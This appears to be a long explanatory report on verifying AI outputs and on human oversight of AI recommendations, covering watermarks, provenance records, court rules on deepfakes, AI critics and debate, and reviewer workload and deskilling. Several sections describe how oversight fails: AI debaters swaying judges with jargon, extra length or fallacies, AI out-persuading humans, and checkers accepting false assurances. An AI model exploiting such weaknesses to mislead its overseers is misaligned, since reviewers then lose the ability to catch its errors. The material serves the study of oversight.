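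A watermark that makes an AI favour certain words is most informative in long texts that nobody has edited. Suppose half of all words count as favoured. A person writing a 200-word letter would use about 100 of them by chance, and the watermark raises this to 130. A person would reach 130 only about once in 75,000 letters, so a count that high is strong evidence of AI. In a 20-word note, the same bias gives 13 favoured words, which a person would reach about 13% of the time. If someone rewords half of the long letter, the count drops to about 115, which a person would reach in one letter in 50.

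Watermarks are becoming more common, partly because new laws in California and the EU require them, as N+ notes. Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it marks text from its Claude models, and Masnick says Google appears to do something similar with Gemini. But a forger can choose a model that adds no watermark, so an official learns little from not finding one.

A reviewer who finds a watermark learns only that someone used a particular company's AI, perhaps to correct the English in a truthful letter. Masnick argues that the EU's rules will fall hardest on people who use the tools properly, which is what would happen if an office treated a watermark as a sign of fraud.

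### Signed records

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the leading open standard for attaching this record to a file, and calls such records Content Credentials.

When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the picture. The camera puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with statements such as which device took the picture and when, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can use software to recalculate the hash, check that it matches, and check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds this to the record and signs the addition.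 An AI generator can likewise sign a statement that it made the image.

The signer is usually a camera maker, a software company or a publisher. A valid signature shows that the signer issued this record for this file and that nobody has altered either since. It doesn't show that the person who emailed the file is who they claim to be.

The record is easy to lose because it is usually stored as metadata, which is information about the file kept in the same file as the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. A program that re-encodes the picture, for instance to make it smaller, may discard the record or leave one whose hash no longer matches.

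Schellmann and colleagues describe one news organisation's attempt to keep these records intact. The software that imported photographs into its system removed the records, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix this. By mid-2026 the records survived inside the newsroom, but they did not reach readers because the organisation's publishing software still did not support them. Most suppliers of publishing software seem to need to make similar updates. Social media platforms, including some whose owners help run C2PA, also regularly strip metadata. Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all support the standard, but an official who opens an attachment will often find no record, whatever camera took the picture.

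A missing record therefore proves nothing, because many cameras never create one and some photographers deliberately avoid it. Schellmann and colleagues point out that newsrooms may send people into hostile countries with ordinary cameras, because a government could use the records to track them. A benefits office that demanded signed photographs would mostly penalise claimants who own old phones.

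An intact record does not make the content true either. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. Provenance can establish that a camera took the picture, but reporters still had to ask weapons experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. In the rent case, the wage figure of £1,840 has excellent provenance, since it came from the employer's own payroll software through an official channel, but it is twice what the claimant earned.

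### Going back to the source

Other checks rely on evidence outside the file, so they work equally well however convincing the file looks.

The official can call the supposed author of a document, using contact details from another source, because the phone number on a forged letter may belong to the forger. If a housing association wrote the letter, the office probably has its number from earlier claims. If the letter is from a private landlord the office has never dealt with, the official might get the owner's name from a property register and write to the address there. He should make the call himself, because voices can be faked too.

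The reviewer can also ask for the original record instead of a copy. For a payslip, that means the employer's payroll entry. For a recorded clip, it means the whole file from the device that made it, which may still have its metadata and will include whatever came before and after the clip.

Tracing a claim to its first source shows how many independent sources support it. In the rent case, every database that shows £1,840 leads back to the employer's payroll filing, and a call to the employer could reveal the mistake. The Sunday Times similarly exposed the errors in the police report on the Maccabi supporters by asking the Dutch police about statements the report attributed to them.

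The usual way to check a website or unfamiliar organisation is lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what others say about whoever runs it. The Stanford researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described this after watching professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and official-looking logos often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look the site up, and reached better conclusions faster. The study compared a few dozen people of different professions, so it doesn't show how much an official would gain from copying the fact-checkers.

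An analyst whose chatbot cites a site in the Pravda network could find out about the network in a minute by searching for the site's name. This technique, called lateral reading, is much less useful for checking a private landlord nobody has written about.

A federal prosecution shows what can happen when nobody checks where a recording came from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the court record. The fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing public suggests that a forensic examination caught it, and nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Calling the informant back to confirm the material would not have helped,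 because he had forged it. Investigators would have needed the original recording device or a witness who did not depend on him.

### How courts handle suspected fakes

Judges settled disputes about authenticity long before AI, and they have mostly kept their old methods. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough to meet it.

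In *Mendones*, the California housing case in which the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake, the judge noticed the fake largely by looking. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Blakes, lists the signs. The witness spoke in a monotone and her lips did not match her words. In another video, the person was in colour and the background in black and white. The judge also suspected many other exhibits but lacked the time, money or expertise to investigate them. A better forger would have left fewer clues, and the judge had no practical way to check for flaws that weren't visible.

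The Canadian case *R. v. Flett* raised the opposite problem. The accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were deepfakes, and wanted the court to exclude the videos unless the prosecution proved them real. The court refused, because the accused had offered no reason to think the videos were fake beyond the existence of AI. It also heard testimony that the people in the videos looked the way the accused did when the police arrested them. As with the claimant's payslip, evidence from outside the disputed record helped settle the matter.

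The Canadian Judicial Council has since issued guidance for judges, which Blakes summarises. The guidance recommends asking where an item came from, who has handled it, how it was created and whether any metadata survives. It warns judges not to rely solely on examining the item, since flaws like those in *Mendones* are becoming rarer.

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a two-step test for deepfakes as a new Rule 901(c). A party who calls an item an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who says it looks genuine will not normally be enough then, because a good fake would look genuine too.

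The first step discourages people from calling every inconvenient video a deepfake. It also makes technical tests more informative. If 2% of all exhibits were fake, about a quarter of the flags from the detector in the earlier example would be right. If 20% of the exhibits that pass the first step were fake, about four in five flags would be right. But a party may be unable to produce the required evidence. Someone with only a compressed copy of a video and no money for an expert may know that the video is fake and still fail at the first step.

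The committee does not yet want to adopt Rule 901(c), mainly because few judges have met the problem, but it is keeping the draft ready in case courts need it. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed by the judiciary's research centre had dealt with a deepfake challenge. This is good evidence that such challenges are rare, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes reach court, because the survey did not count fakes that nobody challenged. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

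### Proposed Rule 707

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees an AI system produced. Suppose a patient sues her doctor for missing a diagnosis and offers an AI system's report as proof. A court would test a human expert's data and methods under Rule 702, but that rule may not clearly apply if the patient submits the report without an expert. Rule 707 would require the AI output to meet the same standards.

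The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections. Some lawyers thought the draft was so broad that it could cover surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The draft would also not address deepfakes, because forgers do not admit to using AI.

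Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the proposed rule to cover only AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. The committee chose to consult specialists before seeking comment on the new version. Baker Botts reports that panellists at the resulting meeting in October struggled to separate AI from ordinary software. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

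The notes to the May draft are useful anyway, because they list questions a judge should ask about an AI system's output. These include whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone could reproduce the output from the system's records, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. A claimant appealing against a refusal could ask the benefits office the same questions about its half-page summary.

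## Can a second AI system help check the first?

Reading files and tracing documents takes time that most officials don't have, so an office might hand some of the checking to another AI system. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which an AI model took 22 seconds to score a summary of a patient's records, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and its scores agreed closely with the physicians'. But a fast second check helps only if it reveals to the official something that the first system got wrong or left out.

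### A critic, a debate and a fact-checker

A critic reads another system's output and lists possible faults. Given the half-page summary of the rent claim and the 60-page file, it might point out that page 42 is a payslip for £920, which the summary does not mention. The official then decides whether the objection is sound.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They hypothesized that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In the rent claim, the system arguing for payment would search the file for evidence against the wage figure and probably find the letter.

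An AI fact-checker splits a text into claims and compares each with sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and then rates it. A medical version in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also rewrites the claims that fail and checks them again, up to three times. Either design would mark the rent claimant's true statement of her income as false if it could consult only the wage database.

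### What a critic adds

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw an AI's critiques. Finding more flaws does not always lead to better decisions, because some flaws are trivial and critics also raise false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a rate of invented objections of 0.8–1.7% on one set of tasks and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems.

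A critic can help an official choose which claims to examine even if it invents some objections. Suppose the first system gets 1,900 of 2,000 claims right, and the critic objects to 60 of the 100 wrong claims and 95 (5%) of the correct ones. The official then has 155 claims to examine, of which 60 are wrong. If he examines only those 155, he will miss the other 40 wrong claims.

People do not always add much to what the critic finds. Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a small model answering maths questions from China's university entrance exam. The model's answers were right 46% of the time, compared with 53% for people who critiqued those answers and 56%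 for people who assessed the model's own critiques.

An AI critique can also make reviewers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can be close together by chance, so the trial is only suggestive.

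### When people believe a wrong fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested their AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, while people recruited online averaged 75.1%. The team then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The majority vote of several people was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

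Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when people could see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found. Seeing this evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the fact-checker's explanation, rating and confidence, they relied on it too much.

Most fact-checking chatbots show a verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured how such verdicts affect people's trust in news. In two studies, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1, searched the web, and began its answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable". It labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study, the type of headline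 and whether the researchers had given it left-leaning or right-leaning sources. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot said "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot said "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

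A verdict of "false" reduced trust slightly more when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because people trusted true headlines more to begin with. People were somewhat better at resisting a wrong verdict of "true". The chatbot's political leaning made little difference. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but re-rating alone would not explain why trust moved in the direction of the verdict in every row.

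Older chatbots were much worse at fact-checking. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which some of the 2,159 American participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. According to He and colleagues, these fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

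The newer chatbot also had an easier job than an official's fact-checker would. The researchers took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up an answer that a person had already worked out. An official's fact-checker would find no published fact-check of a private landlord's letter.

### Debates before a human judge

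*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate between AI models, which gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, when the debaters lacked this advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. A benefits official who has no time to read a 60-page file is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the text.

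Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, for example that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or that it involved a test flight. Some then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, while others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers, right or wrong. Everyone then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned the single adviser.

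The rise in accuracy after debates is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so its members would probably have improved even if they had chosen their second answers by tossing coins. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, and 92 coin tosses would match its final score about one time in eleven. The result was stronger when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight. Accuracy then rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

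AI judges did not benefit consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. An office that replaced the official with a third AI system could therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

Debate may be most useful for keeping people who are already right from being misled. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a session with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. Of the sessions that began with a right answer, they switched in about 36% with the adviser and about 13% with debate.

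Those comparisons are with an adviser that may be arguing for a wrong answer, but an office would compare debate with its existing system, which is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Across two studies, they found no overall advantage for the simple oversight methods they tested, but in the first, arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. An office might therefore save such arguments for claims where it already has some reason to doubt the system.

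### How a persuasive system misleads its judge

A judge who cannot check the arguments may choose the more persuasive side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, the persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the British policy issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but AI still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

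Volume seems to explain much of this advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

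The effect on participants' views shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This fading would not help a claimant, because the official decides soon after reading the argument. But the participants were discussing policy opinions, and nobody had asked them to check anything. An official who consults the file is harder to mislead.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debates about questions with right answers. Each of the 369 participants read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

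That figure may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent could point out the manipulation, as debate is supposed to allow. Limiting both sides to a few short arguments would at least prevent either from gaining an advantage by saying more.

### Different models, the same mistakes

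Two AI systems can agree because both are right, or because they learned the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In multiple-choice results from 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set of results, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

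Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key, where good models would agree because they are right. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two to seven percentage points, so an office that buys its second system from a different company removes little of the problem.

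Adding more models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 80% of the time but made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

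Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used an AI model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead picked applicants independently at random, that share would have been about 0.3%. So when one system undervalues an applicant, a second system may undervalue them too.

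Shared errors also make an AI checker too lenient. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly reports that in 14 of 20 comparisons, at least 70% of AI judges' errors were cases of endorsing a wrong answer.

Searching the web does not make two systems independent if they find the same pages, as two chatbots might when asked about an obscure claim from the Pravda network.

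### Checkers that trust reassurance

AI checkers can also show a form of automation bias. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models look for security flaws in short pieces of code. They gave the models notes from a conventional program that analyses code without running it. They altered some notes so that they wrongly listed a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. A model could detect either error by reading the code.

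False assurances did more damage than false alarms. In a test of seven models the researchers had not used before, four detected a smaller share of real flaws after a false assurance than after true notes about the same code, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model set-ups, and they sometimes improved it, because a model that looked for the supposedly missing check usually found it.

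One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It had apparently missed false assurances mainly because it did not check them, which in a person would be the weak form of automation bias. However, one of the other models disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

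Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but the gain on a second set was smaller and could have been due to chance. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted, worked better. On code reserved for a final test, this raised detection after false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce detection when the notes were true. A second model improved by six points, which could be due to chance.

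The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and a real tool's mistakes may be harder to refute. Still, an office should worry more about a note that reads "income verified" than one that reads "payslip missing", because the checker would turn to page 42 to look for a missing payslip but might not look if the income is already marked as verified.

### When a second system adds information

A second system is most useful when it has evidence that the first did not use. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed earlier, more optimistic research on simple oversight methods and found that the human evaluators' knowledge, which the models lacked, had probably contributed to the good results. For the rent claim, a weaker system that reads only what the claimant sent would be more useful than a stronger one that consults the wage database again.

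The second system also needs claims that it can check, such as whether the file contains a payslip for March. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses such claims to catch omissions. Clinicians list the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several AI models vote on whether each one is there. The models' votes scored 81% for agreement with the majority view of seven physicians, compared with 67% for a single expert, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The method catches only omissions of facts that the clinicians thought to list.

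Finally, the official needs to read the evidence directly. A model's written reasoning is not a full record of how it reached its answer, so a persuasive explanation from the second system is a poor substitute for reading the two lines of the payslip that give the March wage. Showing quotations without a verdict worked best in Jain's experiments, but the quotations stopped helping as people got better at the task. By then, displays that pushed people towards an answer made them less accurate. An office that adds a second system would therefore have to keep measuring whether its officials decide better with it than without it.

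## What time, skill and authority do reviewers need?

An official can use a payslip on page 42 of a file to correct a false wage figure only if they have the time to open the file, the skill to understand what the payslip means, and the authority to act on it. The time needed is the easiest of these to work out before an office buys a system.

### How many cases one person can check

Suppose an official has 360 minutes a day for review and the AI system sends him 400 recommendations. He has 54 seconds for each. If he needs six minutes to open a file and compare it with the summary, he can check 60 recommendations a day, or 15%. To check them all, the office would need seven officials.

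A reviewer who has 54 seconds for each of 400 claims a day can read half a page and perhaps notice an outdated income limit, but he can't look for a missing letter. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, he faces 20 mistakes a day. If he fully checked 60 claims chosen at random, he would find three of the mistakes on average, and the other 17 would go out unread. If he glanced at all 400 instead, he would have to catch more than 15% of the mistakes to do better. He could easily lose that gain by working in haste, because wrongly overriding just 1% of the 380 correct recommendations would add almost four new mistakes.

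The six minutes is an average, and claims with something wrong usually take longer. If each of the three mistakes needs a 15-minute phone call, he has time for only 52 checks. How long a check takes also depends on the question. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. An office could set the workload by timing experienced staff as they check a few dozen claims with no target to meet.

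### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained. A program called PXDX checked each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. PXDX is much simpler than a language model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who reviews automated recommendations.

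Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about six years of full-time work at six minutes each.

One of the denials concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read the medical record and found the test justified.

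Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and that nobody loses care because the reviews come after treatment. It also denied that doctors reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The documents show how little time the doctors spent, but not how many of the denials were wrong.

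Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue Cigna on behalf of 3 million members. Because the request concerns the form of the lawsuit, granting it would not establish that Cigna did anything wrong.

### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) reproduces an intelligence source's account that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male. Another source, whom Common Dreams quotes, said verification took "just a few seconds". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*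 adds that officers approved strikes this quickly even though they knew Lavender misidentified people.

Checking that a target is male can catch only mistakes where the target is female. A man the system had wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check, however long the officer spent on it. To catch that mistake, the officer would have to examine the intelligence behind the marking, and the army reportedly did not require officers to do so.

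The Israeli army disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on a target even if those directives existed. The two accounts conflict more directly over what the system does. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

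### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on unnamed officials to describe the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They described several smaller failures. They said an order for an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, had left less time to finalise the target list. They also said that information about the site had gaps, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians, and people had relied too much on AI.

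The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst had noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures, and the school had its own website.

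Staff prepared the target list with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also relaying Bloomberg, says that Maven did in minutes much of the work that had once taken staff hours, and that some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence. But Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Nobody from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site.

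Former military officials blame the people who maintained the stale data, not AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). That fairly explains where the false record came from, but not why nobody caught it. The database was a shared source, so a reviewer who checked Maven's output against it would have found no discrepancy. The website and the satellite images could have exposed the error, but only to someone with time to look for them. More than 120 members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified the target, and that is still not publicly known. The Pentagon says the incident remains under investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

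Faster targeting leaves reviewers with more to check. The reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If a proper check took six minutes and each reviewer spent six hours a day checking, the military would need 83 reviewers a day instead of 17. Manson also describes a soldier who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

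Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, presents faster planning as an achievement. In a clip in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he says one person did in two weeks the planning that once took 50 to 100 people six months, and for twice as many targets. At 40 hours a week, that would be about two and a half minutes per target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

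### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has lost the skill to do the work. The best-known evidence that AI weakens skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

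Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have caused the drop. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, and the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully when it was off. Patients would be no better off, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

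A later randomised trial did have a comparison group, but it tested learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Some ways of using the assistant, such as asking it to explain concepts, were associated with higher scores. The result matters to a benefits office mainly because new officials may never learn to read a file if they start with half-page summaries.

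Loss of skill also narrows the range of systems that a reviewer can improve. An official who catches 50% of wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of correct ones improves accuracy if the system is right less than about 91% of the time. If the official catches only 35% of wrong recommendations and still overrides 5% of correct ones, review improves accuracy only if the system is right less than 87.5% of the time.

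### When oversight wears out the reviewer

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may be harder to oversee than a system that gives one recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can delete files or spend money before they finish a task, so someone must supervise them as they work, not just check the final result. That person is usually also the user, who has their own work to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People tire of this and start approving without looking. They also get less practice at the task and lose track of what the agent is doing, which leaves them less able to step in when they are most needed.

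Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next round of review.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They reply that using these takes the same attention and judgment that the work erodes. The third is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on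 the preferences of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse.

The argument combines two effects that need different remedies. A break or a change of task may cure fatigue, which sets in within hours, but only practice restores skill, which fades over months. The evidence for fatigue among people who supervise agents is mostly self-reported. Much of the evidence on skill comes from other settings, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, but Bainbridge described the loss of practice in 1983, and nothing about agents suggests that they would be an exception.

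Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes the same and compares it to pilots flying without autopilot. Reviewers might also get some practice during normal work by making their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. This takes longer, and it did not help doctors catch errors in an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. They suggest that it may still help preserve diagnostic skill, but they did not test whether skill lasts.

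Colleagues are another source of skill. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals maintain their expertise partly by consulting and disagreeing with one another, and that a confident AI output may make them less likely to consult a colleague. Short review times also prevent consultation, as when an official has 54 seconds for each claim.

### What it costs to say no

Even a skilled official with enough time may not override the system if it could get them into trouble. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. The EDPS reports that advisers were officially allowed to change a person's category, but that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to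 override.

Targets can have the same effect without any prohibition. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued. The EDPS says that many employees processed them without proper review. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Officials face similar but weaker pressure when they must justify each override in writing but never an acceptance.

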